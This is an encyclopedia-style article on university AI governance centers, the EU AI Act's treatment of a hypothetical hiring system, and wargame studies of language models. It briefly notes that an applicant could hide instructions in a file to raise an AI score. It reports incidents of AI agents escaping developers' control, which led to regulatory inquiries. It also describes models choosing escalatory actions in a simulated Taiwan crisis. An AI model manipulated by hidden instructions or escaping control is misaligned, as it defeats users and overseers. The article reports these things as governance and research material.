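# University Centers for AI Governance and Sociotechnical Safety

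## What university AI governance centers are and where they came from

University AI governance centers are research units that study how law, public policy and social institutions shape artificial intelligence, and how AI changes those institutions. Harvard, Princeton, Oxford, Georgetown and Toronto all have at least one. Most are small. They bring together professors of law, computer science, political science, sociology and philosophy with some salaried researchers and visiting fellows. They write for officials, companies and journalists as much as for other academics. The older centers grew out of work on nuclear arms, internet law or computing policy and took up AI later.

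AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use AI. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits their developers intend. Sociotechnical safety is the view that safety depends on the model and on its users, institutions and setting, so testing the model alone is not enough.

The gap between alignment and governance is easy to see with AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, included in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a London nonprofit that began at Oxford, discusses a user who instructs an agent to do something illegal. Alignment techniques work on the agent's behavior, but they don't assure the other party to a transaction that a human will answer for the act. To provide that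 assurance, Chan and colleagues propose tools outside the agent, such as a protocol that ties it to an authenticated user.

Lawyers, social scientists and alignment researchers would ask different questions about the same system. In an invented example, a retailer buys software that scores job applications out of 100 and ranks them. A lawyer would ask which rules cover the software, whether the vendor or the retailer carries the duties, whether the retailer must tell applicants that a machine scored them, and whether a rejected applicant can demand reasons, and from whom. A social scientist would study how recruiters use the scores. A recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon may open only the top twenty, so a score that the vendor sold as advice in effect decides who is considered. The social scientist would ask who falls below that line and whether recruiters ever overrule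 the ranking. An alignment researcher would examine whether the model learned to find capable workers or only people who resemble past hires, whether it disregards age when instructed to, and whether an applicant can raise the score by hiding instructions in the file.

None of these answers can replace the others. Even if the model passes every test the alignment researcher runs, the retailer could still break the law by telling applicants nothing.

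No single research method would settle all of it either. Doctrinal analysis, which works out what a rule means from its text, purpose, case law and relation to other rules, can establish what the retailer owes its applicants, but not whether retailers comply. Repeated tests of the software show what it does and how reliably. To learn whether the ranking changes recruiters' choices, researchers need an experiment with recruiters. Disclosure audits, in which researchers score companies' published documents against a fixed list, show what a vendor has made public, though the documents may still be wrong. Centers also consult experts to draft guidance on what a careful firm should do. This guidance reflects informed judgment, but the process doesn't measure whether the advice works. To study events that have not happened yet, such as how governments would act in an AI crisis, centers use historical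 cases and wargames, and the results depend heavily on how closely these match the event. Centers use program evaluation to find out whether their own work changed anything.

### Labs, think tanks and state institutes

An alignment lab, whether in a company or a computer science department, employs mainly machine learning researchers. It produces training methods, tests and technical papers, primarily for other people who build models. A government safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, tests models and advises its government. University researchers usually have less access to unreleased models than staff at either, but more freedom to criticize companies and ministers.

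University centers are harder to distinguish from think tanks. *The Post-Program Era* (2018), a Culture Digitally essay on the internet research centers from which several AI centers descend, lists the internet centers' core activities as talks, fellowships and reports. It likens the reports to a cross between a research paper and a press release, in the think-tank tradition. GovAI lists Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) among think tanks, next to RAND. A center at a university can draw on its professors and students and claim academic standing, but it must also follow rules on hiring and money that do not bind a freestanding think tank.

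Funding is a weak point because most centers, unlike departments, have no tuition income and depend on endowments, grants, gifts or corporate sponsorship. According to Culture Digitally, interdisciplinary units without steady tuition income eventually close, partly because foundations much prefer starting projects to sustaining them. The Oxford Internet Institute is an exception because it grants degrees. Another is Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, which opened in 2017 and has a German government commitment of €50 million over five years.

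### Law, computing and security

The first of the four origins was the legal response to the World Wide Web. The web left whole areas of law in need of rethinking, and professors at elite American law schools, many of whom already worked across disciplines, took this on. Berkeley opened its Center for Law & Technology in 1995, and Harvard and Yale followed in 1997. Harvard Law School's *Berkman Gift of $5.4 Million to Support Professorship for Entrepreneurial Legal Studies*, which announced the founding gift, quotes the Harvard center's director, Charles Nesson, on its method: "build out into the space, record as we go, self-study, and publish."

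Besides publishing reports, the Harvard center built the Lumen database, which collects requests to remove material from the internet, and a clinic in which law students give clients free legal help. Harvard made the center a university-wide body in 2008. In 2016 the center received a further $15 million, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Michael R. Klein Supports Future of Cyberspace Exploration and Study*, and took its present name as a result. It was already established when it added AI to its subjects, notably through a joint initiative with MIT.

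Other universities copied the Harvard pattern of faculty affiliates, visiting fellows, frequent talks and public reports. According to Culture Digitally, an umbrella network had about 60 member centers in 34 countries by 2018. More than half were in Europe and only one was in sub-Saharan Africa, so what the centers write about AI and "society" may underrepresent some regions.

Edward Felten, who held a joint post in computer science and public affairs, was the first director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Center to address societal issues driven by technology* (2005), he argued for the center on the grounds that lawmakers were deciding technology policy without understanding the technology, and engineers were not thinking through the social effects of their work or the regulation it might provoke. The center planned 18-month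 projects on subjects such as spam, medical privacy and electronic voting, each ending with a report and a briefing in Washington. Research was to begin in the fall of 2006, after fundraising.

The briefings in Washington have continued. Princeton SPIA, the university's public affairs school, lists sessions for House and Senate staff on AI companions in December 2025 and on AI and jobs in April 2026. The joint staffing also makes some unusual tests possible. In 2026, Princeton CITP researchers evaluated how well chatbots' answers account for state restrictions on election betting, which requires people who know the statutes and people who can question the models systematically.

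Security centers are the oldest American line of AI governance centers. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had worked with Soviet scientists worried about nuclear escalation, saw that universities were not teaching arms control, and in 1973 he founded the program that became the Belfer Center. Its original aim, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*, was to revive serious analysis of nuclear dangers. Five years later, a Ford Foundation grant made it the first permanent research center at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, founded in 2015, took a similar interest in slow-building threats, first in computer networks and later in AI. These centers train people for government and tend to treat AI as a strategic technology, with nuclear weapons as the closest precedent.

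### Oxford and the concern about advanced AI

Oxford's AI governance work grew out of concern about machines that did not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by a former senior FHI researcher who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

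The institute spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute also hired two technical AI safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. Funders influenced what the small staff studied. Sandberg recalls researchers taking on less relevant topics in the early years to pay the bills. Between 2005 and 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin provided a fifth of the institute's funding, for work on systemic risk in insurance that he calls useful but not a natural fit.

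The researchers took up governance alongside technical safety because they came to think that solving the technical problem might not be enough. Someone would still have to make sure that companies and states developed and deployed AI safely. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, and in 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within FHI. GovAI's forerunners were that program and a Yale research group dating from 2016. The governance team became the institute's largest.

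GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and accounts of why differ. Sandberg writes that it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration. GovAI wrote at the time that Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the center's status at Oxford depended on his. It added that the group had already considered a nonprofit, partly for its "much lower administrative overhead." Most likely, the bureaucracy had already pushed the group toward leaving, and the job offer forced a decision.

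When GovAI announced its independence from Oxford, a reader asked how a group with a DeepMind employee as co-leader could study the regulation of AI companies. A GovAI representative replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision. GovAI later published a policy on such conflicts and said that it took no money from private companies. It still relies on philanthropy, and its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). GovAI reports that it spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the previous year's total. In April 2025 it moved its UK office from Oxford to London.

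FHI itself fared worse, but not because it lacked money. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind that grant was then the largest in the Philosophy Faculty's history. From 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, so a large part of the grant went unspent. Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

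In a brief explanation, a spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy." *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, describes other troubles, including the outcry in early 2023 over racist comments in a 1996 email by Bostrom, for which he had apologized. Neither university statement mentions them. Cherwell also quotes an admission from the institute's final report: "We did not invest enough in university politics." The same faculty launched an Institute for Ethics in AI in February 2021, in the middle of the freeze, according to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so hostility to AI as a subject is a poor explanation for the closure. The case also complicates the warning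 about centers that run out of funds, because this one had funds but needed its host's permission to spend them.

The Oxford Martin School launched its present AI Governance Initiative on 4 September 2023, seven months before FHI closed, to anticipate the risks of AI and help officials draft national and international regulation, according to Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals* (2023). The initiative still has ties to FHI. The school had supported FHI from the beginning, and Toby Ord, a longtime FHI philosopher, is now a senior researcher at the initiative. Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, directs it with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and its staff do both technical research and policy analysis. Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) claims influence on debates at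 the UN and in the EU, UK and US, and points to affiliates in senior posts at the EU AI Office and the UK institute. Those posts are good evidence that the initiative's people are in demand, but they don't establish that its research changed any rules.

### Ten centers

Some centers fit none of the four origins. The University of Toronto created the Schwartz Reisman Institute in 2019, after a gift from two business leaders, to study the ethical and social effects of new technology. Its chairs now include AI safety researchers, according to the university's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Georgetown founded CSET the same year, and it has focused on national security from the start. In continental Europe, the information-law institutes at Amsterdam and Leuven are older than Harvard's internet center and took up AI in response to EU legislation.

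| Center | University | Founded | Main method | Current focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center | Harvard | 1973 | Historical and policy analysis | International security, science and technology policy |
| Institute for Information Law (IViR) | Amsterdam | 1989 | Doctrinal analysis | European law on data, media and AI |
| Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) | KU Leuven | 1990, under an earlier name | Doctrinal analysis | EU AI Act, data protection |
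| Berkman Klein Center | Harvard | 1997 | Legal and social research, building public tools | Social media, AI in public life |
| Center for Information Technology Policy | Princeton | 2005 | Tests of AI systems, policy analysis | AI reliability, elections, work |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | UC Berkeley | 2015 | Expert consultation, risk standards | Security and AI risk management |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Georgetown | 2019 | Data-based policy analysis | AI and national security |
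| Schwartz Reisman Institute | Toronto | 2019 | Computer science joined with law and social science | AI safety and its governance |
| Center for Research on Foundation Models | Stanford | 2021 | Model tests, disclosure audits | Transparency of general-purpose models |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford | 2023 | Policy analysis with technical research | Regulation and standards for advanced AI |

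## Legal analysis by European university centers and the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires people to be told that some other systems are AI, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Legal scholars at European universities criticized the first draft and proposed changes, and some later helped to write or enforce the rules. Much of their work is doctrinal analysis. A typical problem is how the Act applies to a hypothetical retailer whose software scores job applications out of 100.

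### One hiring system and three bodies of law

A lawyer would first ask whether the software is an "AI system". The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and is reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A model trained on past hires meets this definition, but a manager's formula that adds one point for each year of experience probably doesn't, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

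The vendor's system is high-risk under the Act. An annex lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only preparatory work. More than 115 civil society groups criticized an earlier version of this exemption in EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023). The final text never exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), where the term includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. Scoring applicants fits that definition, so the vendor cannot claim the exemption by arguing that its score merely prepares the recruiter's decision.

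The vendor is the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer." The vendor must manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, and tell applicants that it uses the system. A retailer that built the software itself would have both sets of duties, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

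Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The retailer would answer that a recruiter makes the decisions. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, this reasoning seems to apply to the 380 applicants whose files the recruiter never opens, though a court might not accept that argument.

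Equality law bans indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group such as older people at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The employer need not have intended it. A rejected applicant must present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the employer, but someone who sees only her own rejection can rarely show a pattern. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a national court may take into account a complete refusal to disclose information.

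The AI Act partly closes this gap. The vendor must document how the system performs on different groups. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request this documentation, but the applicant can't. She can ask the retailer to explain the role the score played in her rejection, but that won't tell her how the system treats older applicants in general.

The laws are also in tension. A company has to know people's protected characteristics to find indirect discrimination, but the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, which include ethnicity but not age. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the Commission's draft allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for bias detection. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 extended this permission.

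### From the expert group to the 2021 proposal

Academics and their centers often claim to have influenced the Act. A link between their work and the Act counts here as documented if an official text credits the academics or they drafted the text themselves. It is plausible if the law moved in the direction they had publicly asked for, even though others wanted the same thing, and coincident if the change merely came after their advice.

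The first channel was the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. Its ethics guidelines of April 2019 called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, but dealt only with the last two. They listed seven requirements, including human oversight, data governance and transparency. Several became legal duties for high-risk systems, and the Act's preamble refers to the guidelines by name. *The EU's draft regulation on artificial intelligence (part 1)* (Yordanova, 2021), from KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP), traces the path from the expert group through a 2020 Commission White Paper to the proposal of April 2021.

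Academics share the credit with others. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that two-thirds of the group's members represented industry, and that members described industry pressure to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. A leaked version of the White Paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication.

### The responses to the proposal

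Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. Under that system, which covers elevators and toys, a manufacturer checks its own product against legal requirements, attaches a CE mark and can then sell it throughout the EU. Most high-risk AI systems would likewise never need an outside assessor. Private standards bodies translate the legal requirements into technical detail, and a manufacturer that follows their standards is presumed to comply. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that for AI, these bodies would in effect write the rules on discrimination and other rights, and the European Parliament would have no binding veto.

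Their doctrinal analysis of national powers rests on the rule that when an EU regulation fully harmonizes a field, member states can't add stricter rules there. The draft AI Act imposed duties for only a small number of AI systems, but its stated scope covered all of them. In a case brought by the tobacco company Philip Morris, the Court of Justice had let states go further because the directive's wording limited harmonization to "certain aspects" of packaging. The draft had no such wording for its scope as a whole. Member states might therefore lose the power to regulate low-risk systems that the Act itself barely regulated.

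The final text partly addresses this. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. The link is plausible, but trade unions also had an obvious interest in the clause. The rules on human oversight changed too. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the need for overseers with "competence, training and authority" appeared only in the preamble. The adopted Act makes providing such overseers a duty of deployers, which is directly relevant to the recruiter who reads twenty files out of 400.

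In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, a group led from the University of Birmingham, judged the draft Act against fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. They explicitly declined to offer a doctrinal analysis, but made recommendations article by article, some of which match the final text. The ban on social scoring, meaning general ratings of people's conduct or character, now covers private companies as well as public authorities, as they recommended. They also asked for a complaints procedure, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had also criticized the lack of a complaints procedure, as had the EU's data protection authorities, so academic influence is plausible but impossible to separate from that of the authorities.

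The group also recommended that outside bodies check more high-risk systems before sale, that people harmed by unlawful systems have a right of redress, and that the Commission have the power to add entirely new areas to the high-risk list. The Act contains none of these provisions. A center that lists only the recommendations that were adopted overstates its influence.

It is also hard to assign the work to particular centers. The published article by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius lists University College London and Radboud University, while its SSRN entry also lists Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR) for Veale. Nathalie Smuha worked in KU Leuven's law faculty, but her paper doesn't list her under CiTiP. IViR and CiTiP can reasonably claim to have contributed to the debate, but crediting either with a particular clause of the Act is harder to justify.

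### General-purpose models and the 2023 appeal

The 2021 draft of the AI Act assumed that a company builds an AI system for a known purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius questioned this assumption using the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. If a user has GPT-3 write Twitter posts, they noted, it is unclear who must disclose that a machine wrote them. They also warned that businesses adapting such a model could take on legal duties they lacked the expertise to fulfil.

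After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina and two co-authors examined a later draft of the Act that would have extended high-risk duties to general-purpose models. They argued that almost any such model could serve some high-risk purpose, so its developer would have to assess an endless list of possible uses. They proposed basic duties for all models, stricter rules for actual high-risk applications, and cooperation between developers and the businesses that build on their models. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires developers to give those businesses documentation. It adds risk-management duties for the most advanced models, identified partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Hacker's work may plausibly have influenced these provisions, but by then legislators were aware of the same problem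 because of ChatGPT.

The academic appeal of September 2023 had the narrower aim of making fundamental rights impact assessments mandatory. In such an assessment, an organization considers whose rights a system could harm, and how, before using it. Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani (2023) published the letter with 100 signatories in *Norma UE su AI, “appello urgente per una solida valutazione d’impatto”*. More than 150 professors had signed by the end of the month (ANSA, 2023). The organizer, the Brussels Privacy Hub, feared that governments would weaken the requirement in the final negotiations. According to dpialab, a Brussels research group whose director signed the letter, the signatories wanted clear criteria, published results, participation by affected people, and a role for independent public authorities.

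The European Parliament's text already contained the duty before the appeal, so the appeal can't be the reason it exists. Others had also defended the duty before the professors did. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023) reports that 150 organizations called for stronger rights protection in the negotiations on 12 July. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* demanded an assessment from every public and private deployer of a high-risk system. A legal opinion from AWO (2023) added the argument that the company selling a system can't fully foresee how a customer's use of it will affect people's rights.

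Article 27 of the final Act is much narrower. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, but not the retailer's hiring system. Deployers must report their results to the authority, but the article doesn't require them to consult affected people. At most, the professors helped keep a weakened version of the requirement in the Act.

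### The Code of Practice

Academic influence is easiest to document in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, because academics led the drafting. The Code sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, who revised the text over several drafts after comments from companies, civil society and other researchers. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright scholar at Goethe University Frankfurt. One vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, was a researcher at the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. The school says that affiliates of the initiative have held senior roles on codes of practice, but does not name them.

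The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The chairs undoubtedly wrote the Code, but that doesn't show whether signatories behave differently because of it.

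| Advice | Commission's 2021 proposal | Present law | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's requirements on oversight, data and transparency | Duties for high-risk systems | Kept; preamble names the guidelines | Documented |
| Academic drafting of the Code of Practice | No such code | Voluntary code for general-purpose models | Documented |
| Right to complain | None | Anyone may complain to an authority | Plausible |
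| Ban social scoring by companies | Public authorities only | Public and private | Plausible |
| Room for stricter national laws | Doubtful for most systems | Protected for workers' rights | Plausible |
| Competent human overseers | Preamble only | Duty of deployers | Plausible |
| Separate rules for general-purpose models | None | Separate chapter | Plausible |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Required of some deployers | Coincident for its origin, plausible for its survival |
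| Wider use of sensitive data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems only | Extended in 2026 | Coincident |
| More outside checks before sale | Mostly self-assessment | Mostly self-assessment | Advice not adopted |

### The law after the 2026 amendments

The retailer's main duties under the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The delay covers the whole annex of stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant must rely mainly on the GDPR and equality law.

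The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to be labelled took effect on 2 August 2026, and companies that ignore them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is also consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the rights assessment.

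General-purpose models are on a different timetable. Their developers' duties began in 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

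The Office therefore relies on outside scientists. Its Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms, advises it on classifying and evaluating models and on the largest risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Six years earlier, he co-wrote *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2020) with Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, a submission from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

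The panel has already contributed to an enforcement inquiry. Its members supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The academic contribution is documented in this case, but the Commission decides what to do with the answers.

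### Product safety and fundamental rights

Critics of the Act's design say that product-safety law is better suited to regulating products such as elevators than to protecting rights. Engineers can largely agree on how much weight an elevator should carry, but how much worse a hiring system may treat older applicants is a legal and political question. Human rights law requires anyone who interferes with a right to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. Smuha and colleagues objected that the draft Act instead let providers judge what remaining risk was acceptable. The Centre for Commercial Law at the University of Aberdeen added that many high-risk uses, such as policing, don't take place in a market.

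Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute repeated much of the objection in 2024, after the text was final. She argued that lobbying by large technology companies and member states had weakened the Act, leaving it with too much self-certification, weak oversight and broad exceptions. She also criticized the EU's companion liability proposals, which she thought neglected non-physical harms such as bias and financial loss.

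There is a good case for the Act's use of product law, because rights claims usually begin after the harm, and only if the victim finds out. A rejected applicant probably won't. Product law makes the vendor test and document its system before selling it, whether or not anyone complains. The Act also leaves data protection law in place, and its final version brings rights into the product system by defining "serious incident" to include breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The EU based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market, and Smuha and colleagues accepted that this legal basis might not allow some of their recommendations.

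The reply is convincing on the vendor's duties before sale but less so on enforcement, which depends on companies' own assessments and on authorities that may have few staff. In 2021 the Commission estimated that enforcement would need 1 to 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called "dangerously optimistic." The right to complain helps, but only if someone notices the problem and an authority chooses to investigate. No one can yet say how well the system protects job applicants, because its main rules for hiring don't apply until December 2027.

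### Whether advisers keep their distance

The second criticism is that academics who helped draft a rule may be slow to call it a failure, and those who hope for another appointment may soften their objections. The conduct of the 2018 expert group supports part of this criticism, since its members accepted weaker language under pressure.

But several people who knew that group closely became prominent critics, and their inside knowledge seems to have sharpened their criticism. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member, wrote a 2019 newspaper article titled "Ethics Washing Made in Europe." Two years later, Karen Yeung, also a member, and Smuha, who had coordinated the group's work as a Commission official, co-wrote the Birmingham response, which found that the proposal failed to protect rights adequately.

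These critics are the easiest cases to find because they spoke publicly, while an adviser who avoids a subject is harder to notice. Members of the Scientific Panel have some protection because they serve in a personal capacity and can propose their own topics, but they discuss those topics with the AI Office, which also tells them where it needs scientific advice. The Office has good reason to want these members, since few experts outside government and industry understand advanced models. To see whether service changes what members write, researchers would have to compare their publications before, during and after their terms with those of similar scholars who never served. The first two-year terms end in 2028.

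## Historical cases, wargames and rankings from international security centers

Security scholars ask whether AI will give one military an advantage over another, whether it could push a crisis toward war, whether a government can hold back a rival by refusing to sell it chips, and which agreements rivals would keep. Governments have no authority above them to enforce such agreements, whereas the lawyers who criticized the AI Act could assume that some authority would eventually enforce it.

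Statements by rival governments helped bring AI into security research. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world." The older American centers already had people and methods from their work on nuclear weapons.

The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen et al., 2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranks 25 countries by technological strength. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, directed the center's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program when the index appeared. Researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) have tested language models in wargames. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies chips and national power and keeps an archive of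 AI laws.

### Lessons from earlier weapons

Belfer's best-known historical comparison is a 2017 report that Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote for Jason Matheny, who then ran the US intelligence community's research agency and later founded CSET. Allen and Chan argued that AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They studied the US government's successes and failures in managing those four technologies and drew three goals for its AI policy: keep the technological lead, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. They also concluded that governments can sometimes manage an arms race they can't avoid.

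The argument depends on how closely AI resembles each case. Nuclear controls work largely because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can produce and inspectors can count. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy onto a drive. The comparison works better for the chips used in training, so proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements often start with chips. But a finished model runs on far less hardware than its training required, so controlling chips is much less effective once a model leaks.

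Aerospace is a weaker match for AI. During the Cold War, governments paid for rockets and military aircraft and could largely dictate what manufacturers built and who could buy it. AI companies sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so a defense ministry is one customer among many and has less power over the product.

Cyber weapons resemble AI more closely, since both are software, both spread easily, and victims of an attack may struggle to identify the attacker. But a small group can write damaging malware cheaply, while only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so for now regulators have only a few developers to watch.

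The 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons program despite having joined it. An AI agreement without verification could fail in the same way. It might be even harder to sustain, because AI is useful to almost every part of a military, while most militaries had little use for biological weapons.

The choice of cases also affects the conclusions. A researcher who compares AI with four technologies that transformed security has already assumed that AI will transform it too. CSET (2021) chose other precedents, including Germany's development of Blitzkrieg between the world wars. Other armies also had motor vehicles and radios, but Germany gained its advantage by reorganizing its forces around them. CSET also used the Industrial Revolution, which gradually made new resources and industrial capacity central to national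 power. A government that takes nuclear weapons as its model will try to restrict supply, while one that takes Blitzkrieg as its model will put more effort into training and reorganizing its own forces. Officials can't learn from history which of these precedents applies, but comparing several at least makes them state which features of AI they are relying on.

### Human experts and language models in a Taiwan crisis

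*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models act like human experts in wargames. It reports that early US military attempts to replace human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons. Three of the six researchers belonged to CISAC, and the lead author also worked at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, so the study brought security and technical researchers together.

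The 214 human participants had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional confrontation in 2026 between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation.

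In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties regardless of what a team had recommended. In the second move, each team chose how to respond. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate.

The language models played the same game separately. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each received the briefing and descriptions of six imaginary players, wrote a discussion among those players, and then chose actions. Each model played 80 games in each version of the setup.

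GPT-3.5's rate of choosing an action did not differ statistically significantly from the human teams' rate for 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could easily miss moderate differences, so these counts probably overstate the similarity.

All three models were more likely than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than them. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

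The discussions were poor because the imaginary players rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when they told the models that players had to debate. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the actions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use models as cheap substitutes for human players, because one purpose of a wargame is to see how different people decide.

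In the same experiment, telling the human teams that the AI weapon was inaccurate, or that its crew was badly trained, did not significantly change their recommendations, while China's posture did. Each comparison had roughly 24 teams on each side, so only a fairly large effect would have been detectable. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that experts will become more cautious when told that a system is unreliable.

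### Nuclear games between models

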